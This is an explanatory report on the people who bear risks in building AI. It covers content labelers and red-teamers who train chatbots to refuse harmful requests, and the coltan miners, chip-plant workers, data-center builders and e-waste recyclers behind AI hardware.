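When moderators remove a post, they also produce an example that can train software to remove similar posts. Chatbot makers pay for such examples directly, through data work, which means labeling, rating, writing or checking the material that companies use to train and test AI systems. To build a model that refuses harmful requests, somebody has to provide examples of harmful material. At that stage the employer has no existing machine to use instead of a person, because the person's judgments are needed to build it.

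### How people teach a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge sample of the internet, which includes abuse, threats and instructions for crimes. At that point, it will continue a hateful prompt as readily as a polite one. Developers have usually corrected this in four steps, and until about 2022 people did most of the work in each:

1. **Collecting or writing examples.** Workers gather harmful text, or write requests that a dangerous user might make.
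2. **Labeling.** Workers mark whether each passage is, say, sexual or violent, and how severe it is. A classifier trained on these labels can screen both the model's training data and its answers.
3. **Comparing answers.** The model gives several answers to one request, and a worker picks the best. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that it scores highly.
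4. **Attacking the model.** In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model produce harmful output. Successful attacks become new training examples.

In the third step, if the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). If the first answer scores two points higher, that probability is 88 percent. The scores become reliable only after many comparisons. To teach a model that refusing is better than helping with a crime, a worker may have to read the answer that helps. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

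### OpenAI and Sama

OpenAI's contracts with Sama, which also moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, are the best-documented case of this work. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, which about three dozen people labeled. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in detail. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of such text for ChatGPT and to help remove it from the training data.

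Junior labelers earned a basic wage of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a risk premium of about $70 (41 percent) because the material was explicit. Their total pay after tax was $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, but that figure is probably before tax, so the labelers may have earned about the same as a receptionist on minimum wage.

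OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered offices, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, so the gap was not all profit. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 in total, which would buy 12,000 hours at that rate. Doubling a take-home wage of $1.50 an hour for those hours would have added only about $18,000.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. Four people who agreed to talk to a reporter cannot show how common such harm was. The parties also disagreed about the conditions:

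| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Left pay to Sama |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; some had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time | Understood that individual sessions were available |
| Why the work ended early | Managers blamed press coverage of Sama's Facebook work | OpenAI's instructions for an image project included illegal content | Miscommunication about the images |

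The image project was a pilot in February 2022. Sama delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images for $787.50, or 56 cents each, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama canceled all its OpenAI work within weeks. The image request and the critical article about Facebook moderation came in the same month, so both could have contributed to the cancellation.

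OpenAI used people because no adequate detector existed and it needed human labels to build one, not because wages were low. Sama defended its pay by saying that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour, according to BigDATAwire. Even at $45, the 12,000 hours would have cost $540,000, which a company discussing a $29 billion valuation could have afforded. Cheap labor influenced who read the passages and how well the companies protected those workers, but OpenAI would probably have hired people even at several times the price.

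By March 2023, Sama had stopped text labeling and content moderation to focus on labeling images and video. Complaints about disturbing material continued, and some of the former workers who sued in 2026 had labeled video from Meta's smart glasses.

### Pay and conditions in 2025 and 2026

American data workers report earning far less than Sama's $30 to $45. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is by AWU-CWA, the Communications Workers of America union for workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers through social media and worker networks between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. Unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

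Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. Someone paid for 29 hours at $15 an hour who waits another three hours without pay effectively earns $13.59 an hour, or $11.76 if the unpaid wait is eight hours.

Employers asked 70 percent of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could refuse the content or change projects, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A worker at the contractor Telus described videos of people dying and of animal torture, and said that refusing such tasks might leave them with no work. About 62 percent said their employer offered no mental health support. Only 1 percent had a limit on time spent with sensitive material, although such limits can be cheap.

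*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 companies that do data work or moderation, with operations in 43 countries. The extent of the work is hard to measure because outsourced workers' contracts may call them customer service representatives. The researchers also surveyed 81 workers through the network of the African Content Moderators Union, some of whose leaders helped write the paper. Of the workers surveyed, 78 were or had been moderators and three had worked only as labelers. Most who gave a location were in Kenya, and 67 of the 81 were unemployed.

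Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less, compared with an average of $590 in Kenya. Of those who answered a question about problems at work, about 86 percent reported high emotional stress and 75 percent a lack of psychological support. The sample can't establish how common these problems are among current labelers, but the low pay is consistent with Sama's payslips.

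Some Kenyan workers have organized through the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health care and an end to strict secrecy agreements. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia. Asia had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company, then worked a second job writing sexual messages to strangers behind a chatbot persona. He developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual problems. His account doesn't establish how much each job contributed, and the association has a cause to promote, but the account shows that data work can involve much more than brief exposure to unpleasant text.

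### When testers have to write the abuse

Unlike moderators, who judge what someone else has made, red-teamers may have to write harmful material themselves. A tester might pretend to be an abuser for hours, looking for wording that gets a model to help. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) compares this with the strain on actors who play violent characters, and warns of moral injury, the distress of doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values.

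There is little direct evidence on red-teamers' health. For a study by Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022, Anthropic had about 300 American crowdworkers attack its models. Those who answered a survey generally enjoyed the task and felt it served a good purpose. But the workers chose their own topics, knew the task could be upsetting, and had an incentive to please the company paying them. In 2024 OpenAI listed psychological harm to testers among the drawbacks of red-teaming. Nobody seems to have followed red-teamers over time or given them clinical interviews like those given to moderators in Seattle.

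How companies pay testers can add to the strain. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks in which workers had two hours to break a model and earned nothing if they failed. Testers paid only for success have a reason to continue after the material becomes upsetting, just as coal miners paid by the ton had a reason to delay propping the roof.

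Better models are also harder to attack, which lowers hourly earnings for testers paid per successful attack. If each attempt takes two hours, a success pays $40, and four in five attempts succeed, the tester averages $16 an hour. If a safer model cuts the success rate to two in five, the average falls to $8 an hour for the same exposure. Paying by the hour would remove this problem.

On January 17, 2025, several of these contract workers sued Scale AI, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem in federal court in California. They allege that the companies failed to disclose how disturbing the work would be (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*). Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability* lists depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury among the claimed harms. The case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, does not appear to have produced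 a finding on whether the work caused these illnesses.

As independent contractors, they usually have no workers' compensation to fall back on, so they have to prove that the companies were at fault.

### Why workers often get no useful warning

Extra pay can make up for danger only if workers know about the danger before they accept a job. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people who design online tasks, 16 of them in industry, how they decide what to disclose. Most knew that hate speech or violence could upset people, but they relied largely on intuition to judge how much was too much. One assumed that crowdworkers were used to such material from the internet. Another learned about the harm only when a worker wrote that the task had given him PTSD.

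Some designers left warnings vague or omitted them because they thought an accurate task description was enough. Others feared that a warning would reduce the number of participants, delay the project or influence the answers. For example, telling people to look for bias in job advertisements could skew the results of a study on whether they notice it. But that doesn't justify hiding the risk of graphic violence, and a general warning can often protect workers without revealing the exact question.

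Warnings could even improve the data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to prepare workers properly. Companies also seemed to do little to enforce their own rules. One designer said ignoring them would have no consequences, and only one of the 23 designers described a department that checked every part of a task before launch. So pressure to finish quickly often mattered more than written guidelines.

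In a follow-up study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives in the United States, Britain and the EU. They found participants mostly through referrals, but also through LinkedIn and Reddit. Workers wanted to know what the images or text would contain and how severe it would be. Many wanted platforms to respect their choices about which content to avoid, and to let them stop partway without losing all their pay or harming their reputation.

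A platform representative suggested telling workers the odds of seeing harmful content, such as 1 in 100. That could mislead them unless the platform also gave the odds for a whole shift. If each item independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful, someone who reviews 200 items has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful item.

Even specific warnings have limits. One worker didn't realize that she never wanted to see people getting injured until a task showed her a violent fight. Others said some colleagues ignored warnings because they needed the money. Partial payment for unfinished tasks would help in both cases because workers would lose less money by stopping.

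Pay was harder to agree on. One worker earned $12.50 an hour for such tasks, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some designers worried that higher pay would tempt vulnerable people, and one suggested not disclosing the extra amount. But workers could not then weigh the money against the danger, which is the purpose of a risk premium. The platform representative who suggested giving odds also proposed a better option, which was to let workers choose between a few harmful tasks and a larger number of harmless ones for the same total pay.

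### What models have taken over

*Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a model's. A model first answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against a written principle and revises it. Developers train the model on the revisions. The model then writes pairs of answers, and another model uses the principles to pick the less harmful answer in each pair. These choices, instead of human comparisons, train the reward model to prefer harmless answers.

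People still wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, or 23 percent, while a model wrote the rest. Human workers also continued to judge which answers were most helpful. The method removed most of the human work of comparing harmful answers, but only part of the work of writing harmful prompts.

Labor costs were probably not the main reason for the change. If a worker reads 200 passages in a nine-hour shift, Sama's contract rate comes to about 56 cents a passage, so 182,831 judgments would cost around $103,000. That is small compared with the cost of building a leading model. Speed matters more, because a developer that changes its rules can have a model redo the labels without hiring and training people again. Anthropic has also cited sparing people from disturbing content as an advantage.

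Later methods relied even less on human labor. In 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* described how to teach a model to reason about written safety rules without human-written answers or reasoning to copy. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it had trained classifiers to block dangerous requests using synthetic data (examples generated by models). Three years earlier, OpenAI had needed Sama's workers to build a similar detector. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic focused on weapons that could cause mass casualties, and text about chemistry is less likely to traumatize a reader than descriptions of child abuse.

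Models can also attack other models. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind found tens of thousands of offensive replies by using one model to write test questions for another and a classifier to flag the replies. But automated attacks tend to be repetitive, and people often find new kinds. Anthropic offered outside experts rewards of up to $15,000 for breaking its 2025 classifiers, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

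Developers still hire ordinary data workers too. According to Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models, these workers helped choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reported that Mercor, a $10 billion startup whose clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was still hiring contractors in April 2026 to give training feedback.

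People must also check the models that judge other models. Suppose a model judges harmful content correctly about 97 percent of the time, and a developer wants to measure its error rate to within half a percentage point. People would have to check about 4,500 randomly chosen examples, whether the model judges a hundred thousand passages or a hundred million, so automation could greatly reduce human exposure. But if the developer wants the same precision for each of 20 kinds of harm in each of ten languages, people would have to check about 900,000 examples, and might have to start again when the rules change.

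### Where the exposure has gone

Human exposure per harmful passage labeled has almost certainly fallen since 2021, but whether total exposure has fallen is unknown because developers don't publish how many hours people spend on disturbing material. Qian and colleagues write that crowdworkers get more complex and sensitive tasks as software takes over routine labeling. This is plausible, but they cite earlier research rather than measuring the change themselves.

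Some of the work has moved to specialists, though not all of them earn much more. The experts who tested Anthropic's classifiers could win thousands of dollars. But a biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that companies had recruited experts and then given them the same work as everyone else. Independent contractors in the survey earned a median of about $21 an hour, not counting any time spent looking for tasks.

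The work has also become harder to see. Three dozen people in one Nairobi office could compare experiences and show a reporter their payslips, but a person who takes single tasks from home may not know which company will use the answers and often has to sign a secrecy agreement. GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, uses at least seven other companies to employ some of its workers. If one of these workers becomes ill, each company in the chain can say another was responsible.

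Platforms could use the kind of records they already keep to detect when someone has spent too long on violent content, without collecting more personal data. They record how long workers take, and Outlier also uses identity checks and screen monitoring, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this monitoring in Europe in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that workers agree to its practices.

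### Why workers want to keep the jobs

When Sama told its labelers that it was ending the OpenAI work to protect them, they replied that the work supported their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. The members of the African union also object to their pay and conditions, but Pidoux and colleagues say the members do not reject the work itself.

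Many American data workers value working from home. About a third of those in the union survey reported a disability, and one moved to online work after repeated COVID infections. Others look after children between tasks. In Europe, WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers, which researchers distributed as a short task on several platforms. Many respondents were highly educated, and they were often migrants or people caring for relatives.

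These circumstances make the income valuable, but they also weaken workers' bargaining position. A parent who can't afford childcare may accept disturbing tasks at $14 an hour because a job outside the home would leave even less money after paying for childcare. Shorter exposure and a real right to refuse tasks would reduce the harm to that parent without taking away the pay, whereas removing the work would end both. The work may not last, since 36 percent of the American workers surveyed thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

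## What risks do people take to build and discard AI hardware?

The chatbots that data workers rate and attack run on servers. Other people face physical danger when they mine the metals for those servers, make the chips, build the data centers that house them, and take the servers apart a few years later.

The best-documented harm comes from mining tantalum, a metal used in capacitors. A tantalum capacitor stores a lot of charge in a small space, which helps keep the voltage steady when a processor suddenly draws more power. The metal comes from an ore called coltan, and about 15 percent of the world's supply is mined around Rubaya, a town in eastern Congo. The armed group M23 has held the mines there since April 2024. UN experts say Rwanda backs the group, which Rwanda denies.

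### Digging coltan at Rubaya

More than 10,000 people work at Rubaya, according to BBC's *DR Congo's M23 conflict*. Many work 12-hour shifts in hand-dug tunnels as deep as 15 meters, according to Mining Weekly's *Inside the mine that feeds the tech world and funds Congo's rebels* (2025). Porters carry the rubble up in sacks, and other workers, including women and children, wash out the ore in shallow basins. A former miner quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said that one pit could hold 500 people, and that a collapse could affect many pits at once because the tunnels run parallel.

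On January 28, 2026, a collapse at the Rubaya coltan mine in eastern Congo killed at least 227 people, according to an adviser to the rebels' governor cited in Reuters' *Rubaya coltan mine collapse in eastern Congo kills more than 200*. Le Soft International's *Plus de 300 morts à Rubaya* (2026) reports that local civil society groups counted at least 300 dead and about 100 missing.

Another collapse followed on March 3. Congo's government said it killed more than 200 people, including 70 children, according to AFP's *DR Congo mine landslide death toll tops 200* (2026). An M23 official told AP that there had been no landslide and that bombs had killed about five people. A miner told AP he had helped recover more than 200 bodies and that pit owners did not want the true number known. Three days later, a third landslide hit the area and killed at least 300 people, according to an unconfirmed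 count in *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), a bulletin from ECHO, the EU's humanitarian office.

Even a cautious count implies a high risk of death. If the first two collapses killed 400 people and 20,000 work at the site, one in 50 died. At the income-scaled value of $107,000 per life, the expected harm is $2,140 per worker. That is more than the $1,800 a miner would earn in a year of 300 days at $6 a day. Miners earned less than $3 a day before M23 arrived, and many say their pay has at least doubled since, according to IPP Media's *In DR Congo's Rubaya, coltan is both boon and bane*. Some of the dead were not miners, and 2026 may be an unusually bad year, but even a quarter of that death rate would put the expected harm at about 30 percent of pay.

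Some miners cannot refuse the work. Amnesty International interviewed 26 people for an investigation summarized in allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026). The investigation found that M23 forced people to dig, often keeping them underground for more than a week, and documented the killing of 18 miners at Rubaya and Lomera, a gold mine. One man said that after he reported his brother's killer, M23 jailed him and made him work for two weeks without pay. Neither M23 nor Rwandan officials answered Amnesty's request for comment.

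Machines could do much of the digging. Australian companies already get tantalum as a by-product of mechanized lithium mining. At Rubaya, a few excavators could cut the slopes into terraces that are less likely to slide. But few investors would put equipment in a mine that M23 controls, and the group collects its taxes whether or not miners survive. In February 2026 Congo offered the mine to American investors, according to *Congo offers tantalum deposit under M23 control to US in minerals pact*. An industrial mine would probably employ far fewer people, as in Kolwezi.

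Server buyers could easily afford to pay for the harm. UN experts estimated that smugglers took about 120 tonnes of coltan a month from Rubaya to Rwanda in 2024, or 1,440 tonnes a year. At $107,000 per death, 400 deaths come to about $30 per kilogram of that ore. If the ore is a quarter tantalum and a server contains 100 grams of the metal, paying for the deaths would add about $12 to the cost of a server. At $10 million per death, it would add about $1,100. A server with eight leading AI processors costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The 100 grams is a guess, but the real amount would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

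### Who buys the ore

Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of where the ore goes, drawing on customs data and more than 70 interviews. Traders pay a tax of $7 a kilogram, carry the receipt past M23's roadblocks, and cross the border at Goma in view of Rwandan officials. One trader said that $4 of the tax went to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government. On 120 tonnes a month, M23's share would be $480,000, though the UN estimates that M23 earns at least $800,000 a month from Rubaya's coltan.

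Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 in 2025. Seven companies handled almost 85 percent of the exports between January 2023 and September 2025, and Global Witness concludes that at least five of the seven bought ore from Rubaya. The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. ITSCI, in the last column, is the main scheme for tracing minerals in Rwanda.

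| Exporter | Evidence of buying Rubaya ore | Action by ITSCI |
|---|---|---|
| African Panther Resources | Five traders said they sold to it | Suspended in March 2025, reinstated three months later |
| Kanzamin | Four traders and an employee | Not suspended |
| Boss Mining Solution | One trader and a UN report | Not suspended |
| Philbert Trading Minerals | Two smugglers | Suspended in November 2025 |
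| Sunrise Metal Company | Offered to buy from a researcher posing as a Rubaya trader | Suspended in April 2025 |

Sunrise's reported offer to buy does not show that it made a purchase, and elsewhere Global Witness writes only that it suspects the company. Several people describe actual sales to the other four companies, but they are anonymous, and no published document links a particular shipment to a particular pit. African Panther has previously denied buying conflict coltan. Sunrise and the other three companies did not reply.

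The companies that bought from these exporters dispute the findings. Traxys, a Luxembourg trader that bought nearly all of African Panther's coltan until March 2025, said the ore it bought differed in mineral content from Congolese ore and came from specific Rwandan mines. Traxys said it stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025. Halcyon, in the United Arab Emirates, confirmed buying from Kanzamin but denied that the ore came from Rubaya.

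The evidence gets weaker further along the supply chain. Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan, and thinks at least four of them probably handled ore connected to the war. Three of the four are Chinese and deny handling such ore. The fourth, Ulba in Kazakhstan, bought from East Rise, a Hong Kong company that the United States sanctioned in August 2025 for trading conflict minerals. Ulba says the ore it bought from East Rise had no link to conflict and that it stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

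Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all list smelters from this group in their supply chains. That doesn't prove their servers contain metal from Rubaya, because smelters usually mix ore from several countries, and nobody can then trace which ore went into which capacitor. allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026) says such brands may have received it "unwittingly". Nvidia and Microsoft did not reply to Global Witness. Amazon did not reply at first, but issued a response in July (Amazon, 2026).

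It is also unclear how much of the tantalum goes into AI. allAfrica's *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (2026), a Global Witness commentary, calls AI servers a driver of rising demand but gives no share, and phones, cars and jet engines also use the metal. So nobody can say how many of Rubaya's deaths to attribute to AI. But more demand makes the mines more valuable to whoever controls them. Argus Media (2026) reports that prices in Rwanda jumped when the January collapse interrupted the ore supply.

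### How smuggled ore passes the checks

Rwandan law requires exporters to trace their minerals. Under ITSCI, government officials attach a numbered tag to each bag of ore to show that it came from an approved mine. One smuggler told Global Witness that the exporter put tags on the Congolese bags in Kigali, Rwanda's capital. Another said he could phone the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. Once the bags are tagged, the paperwork describes the ore as Rwandan.

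ITSCI says its system works, citing its suspensions and the incidents it reports, including 70 in 2025 that involved implausible output or misused tags. It also doubts the UN's estimate that 120 tonnes a month were smuggled into Rwanda from May 2024, because that would have added about 960 tonnes by the end of the year, and tagged exports rose by only about 300. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 took the mines. Some ore may also have left Rwanda unrecorded, since other countries reported importing over 2,900 tonnes from Rwanda in 2024, about 500 more than it officially exported.

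Suspended exporters can move to a rival scheme called Better Mining. Philbert joined the same month ITSCI suspended it. Better Mining denies tagging any ore from the conflict.

The next check comes at the smelter. There are few smelters, and ore can't be traced to a mine once it is melted, so the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, audits how each smelter investigates its suppliers. Auditors are supposed to check whether a mine could plausibly have produced the amount the smelter bought. But they usually don't know how much other smelters bought from the same mine. Suppose a Rwandan mine digs 10 tonnes a year, and traders sell 10 tonnes under its name to each of four smelters. Each auditor sees a plausible 10 tonnes, so 30 tonnes of smuggled ore pass the audits.

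All eight smelters passed their audits in 2024 and 2025. RMI calls the criticism unfounded and says some shipments may appear in a later audit because ore can sit in a warehouse for more than a year. That could explain individual cases, but auditors still can't compare sales across smelters. Samsung told Global Witness it had no concerns about one of the Chinese smelters, citing the RMI audit. But Apple had told its suppliers that their smelters must stop buying from Congo and Rwanda, because it feared that certification no longer worked there.

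German scientists developed a laboratory test that could help trace ore to its mine by its chemistry, but Rwanda has refused to use it, saying it is unreliable. Routine tests can also raise suspicion about where ore came from. One sample in Rwanda contained over 41 percent tantalum, while Rwandan coltan typically contains much less.

### What Section 1502 did

American law relies heavily on these schemes. Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act applies to companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. Each year they must make a reasonable inquiry into whether the metal came from Congo or a neighboring country. If they have reason to think it did, they must investigate the supply chain and publish a report, but the law does not forbid them to buy from armed groups. In 2014 a court struck down part of the SEC's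 rule because it forced companies to describe their own products as not "conflict free". In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the investigation.

The law had large effects in Congo anyway, because many buyers found it easier to leave than to investigate. Laura Seay, an American political scientist, wrote in 2012 that the resulting boycott had put between tens of thousands and 2 million miners out of work. The range is wide because there was little data. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea later compared villages near the affected mines with others, and found that the probability of infant death rose by at least 143 percent. They suspect that mothers who lost income bought less health care.

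Violence seems to have increased too. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt found in 2018 that after the law, battles became 44 percent more common and looting 51 percent more common in areas with an average number of gold mines. Armed groups may have moved to gold areas because gold is easier to smuggle than coltan, or they may have robbed civilians once they had fewer miners to tax.

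Supporters of the law reply that Congo's president halted mining in the east for six months from September 2010, so the studies partly measure the effects of his ban. The Enough Project, an American advocacy group, also cited surveys in which most miners of tin, tantalum and tungsten worked at sites without armed groups. That may be true, but soldiers who leave a tantalum mine can do as much harm elsewhere. A 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

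Amnesty and Global Witness now want companies to stop buying coltan from Rwanda unless there is proof that it wasn't smuggled. This would hurt M23 more than a disclosure rule does, but the miners would again lose their income first. Neither group's proposal includes a fund to support the miners.

### Illness in chip plants

In chip plants, machines already do most of the handling. Overhead carriers move silicon wafers in sealed boxes between tools that coat, etch and heat them. People are most at risk when they open those tools to clean or repair them, and contractors often do this work. In May 2024, two maintenance workers at Samsung's Giheung plant in South Korea received radiation burns to their hands from an X-ray device whose safety switch failed to shut it off.

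Chemicals have probably harmed far more people. In the 1980s Harris Pastides and colleagues studied women at an American chip plant and found that 39 percent of pregnancies in one production area and 31 percent in another ended in miscarriage, compared with 18 percent among unexposed women. A larger, industry-funded study also found a higher risk and linked it to certain solvents. American companies agreed to phase these out, but Bloomberg reported in 2017 that Korean plants had kept using them for years.

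Hwang Yu-mi started work at Samsung's Giheung chip plant as a teenager and died of leukemia in 2007, at 22. Her father, a taxi driver, campaigned for more than a decade before Samsung apologized in 2018 and agreed to pay sick workers up to 150 million won each, about $133,000. In 2019 a Korean government agency published a ten-year study of about 200,000 chip workers. Women in the industry were 2.3 times as likely to die of leukemia as working women in general, and 3.7 times as likely to die of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Deaths from either disease were rare, and the study could not identify a particular chemical as the cause. Chipmakers keep many of their formulas secret, which makes it harder for sick workers to prove their claims.

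Most of these people fell ill before the AI boom, so their cases are evidence that making chips is hazardous, but AI did not cause them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI processors, said these processors brought in around 15 percent of its revenue in 2024, and the share has grown since. Because AI chips are expensive, they make up a smaller share of the wafers that workers handle than of revenue. No country seems to count illness by the type of chip a plant makes.

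### Deaths and heat on data center sites

Building data centers employs many more people. Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2026 that construction employment tied to data centers in the United States was 319,000 jobs above trend. Most of the workers are electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and laborers employed by subcontractors, several steps removed from the technology company that will use the building.

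Nobody publishes a count of injuries among data center construction workers. US statistics sort deaths by the employer's industry, so an electrician who dies at a data center is counted under electrical contractors, along with electricians who wire houses. Reports of single deaths in 2025 and 2026 are not enough to tell whether data centers are more dangerous than other sites. In 2023, American construction had 9.6 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. At that rate, 319,000 data center construction jobs would mean about 31 deaths a year. Some of those workers would otherwise have been on other building sites, so the boom adds fewer deaths than that. The death rate at data centers may also differ from the construction average, because the work involves less roofing than housebuilding but more high-voltage equipment. Crews sometimes switch on that equipment in one hall while others are still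 building the next.

Heat is a particular danger because many of the sites are in Texas and Arizona. The government recorded 479 heat deaths among American workers from 2011 to 2022, surely an undercount, since doctors may record only the heart attack that the heat caused. The federal safety agency says that almost half of the workers who die of heat die on their first day, before their bodies have adapted, so a hiring boom is dangerous. Giving new workers shorter shifts for a week or two costs little. But in 2023 Texas passed a law overriding local rules that required water breaks on building sites.

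Robots can drill ceilings and mark out floors, and factories can assemble entire electrical rooms that crews lift into place. This moves some of the work indoors and closer to the ground. People still pull the cables and connect the equipment, because no robot does that reliably in a half-finished building. Data center electricians are in short supply and can earn well over $100,000 a year with overtime. Some of that may be extra pay for taking risks, although long hours and distance from home would also raise their pay.

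### Taking servers apart

The UN's *Global E-waste Monitor* reports that the world discarded 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, and that official records show only 22 percent was properly collected and recycled. Much of the rest goes to small workshops and scrapyards in countries such as Ghana, Nigeria and India. Workers there break equipment open with hammers, burn the plastic off cables to get the copper, and sometimes use acid to recover gold. Most work for themselves or for a scrap dealer, so no employer owes them compensation for injuries.

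Chimere Ohajinwa and colleagues surveyed 279 electronic waste workers in three Nigerian cities for a 2018 study. Sixty-eight percent had been injured in the previous six months, mostly with cuts to their hands, and only 18 percent used protective gear. Gloves would have prevented many of those cuts, but not the slower harm from lead and smoke.

Low-paid people have done this work in rich countries too. American federal prisoners broke up old computers and monitors for years, and in 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general found that many had worked without adequate protection from lead and cadmium.

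Shredders can process whole machines. Apple has a robot that takes apart iPhones, but only the models it was built for. Discarded servers should be easier to take apart by machine, because a data center retires thousands of identical ones at once. Large operators usually reuse the parts or send them to specialist recyclers, partly to destroy the data. If they sell old servers instead, they may lose track of them.

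AI's share of this waste is still small. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce between 1.2 million and 5 million tonnes from 2020 to 2030. Even the upper figure is less than 1 percent of the electronics the world will probably discard in those years. Nobody records whether an injury came from dismantling a server or an old television.

The danger can continue after a scrapyard closes. In July 2021 the authorities in Accra, Ghana's capital, demolished the Agbogbloshie yard, one of the best-known places for burning cables. Many workers set up again at smaller sites nearby.

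## Will better AI and cheaper robots end dangerous human work?

Robots could one day strip cables in Accra or dig coltan at Rubaya, but they would first have to cost less than human workers. AI makes robots cheaper to use because engineers no longer have to program every motion in advance. But if AI also replaces office workers, many of them will look for manual jobs, which may lower wages for that work and delay the switch to robots.

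Accountants who leave office work are more likely to take jobs in shops, warehouses and delivery than to go straight into sewer work. The people who would have held those jobs may then have to take worse ones. Pay would probably fall first in jobs that need little training, which include much of the hazardous work in poor countries.

If *K* is the whole yearly cost of a machine, an employer that counts only its own costs buys it when *K* < *n*(*w*₀ + *a* + *pL*). The ten workers in the earlier example each earn $1,900 a year in a job that kills one in 500 a year, and together they cost their employer $19,040. If AI cuts the yearly cost of a machine that could replace them from $40,000 to $17,000, the employer buys it at current wages. But if displaced office workers push the safe wage down from $1,800 to $1,500 and the risk premium from $100 to $50, the ten workers cost 10 × (1,500 + 50 +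 4) = $15,540, and the employer keeps them. If the machine's cost then falls to $15,000, the employer buys it.

Lower pay also raises the unpaid risk for each worker, from $196 to $246 if *V* stays at $150,000. The full cost of the ten workers is now $18,000, more than the $17,000 machine. Before AI, people did this job because they were cheaper than the machine even at full cost, but now they do it because someone other than the employer bears the harm.

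### What robots cost and do in 2026

Factories used a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are arms that repeat a fixed motion in one place. China installed 59 percent of the robots added that year, according to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

Humanoid robots attract more attention because one design could in theory do many jobs in places built for people. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025. It adds that most current uses are specialized, often need a remote operator, and lack a strong business case in industry. Sales have since grown quickly. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 shipments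 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that may include smaller models.

Many of these robots are not doing ordinary work. *The Jobs Humanoid Robots Are Actually Taking in 2026* (Hale, 2026) puts the number in real paid jobs at only about 200. That figure comes from a small technology site and may be too low, but large orders are often still plans. For example, the logistics company GXO aims to use up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

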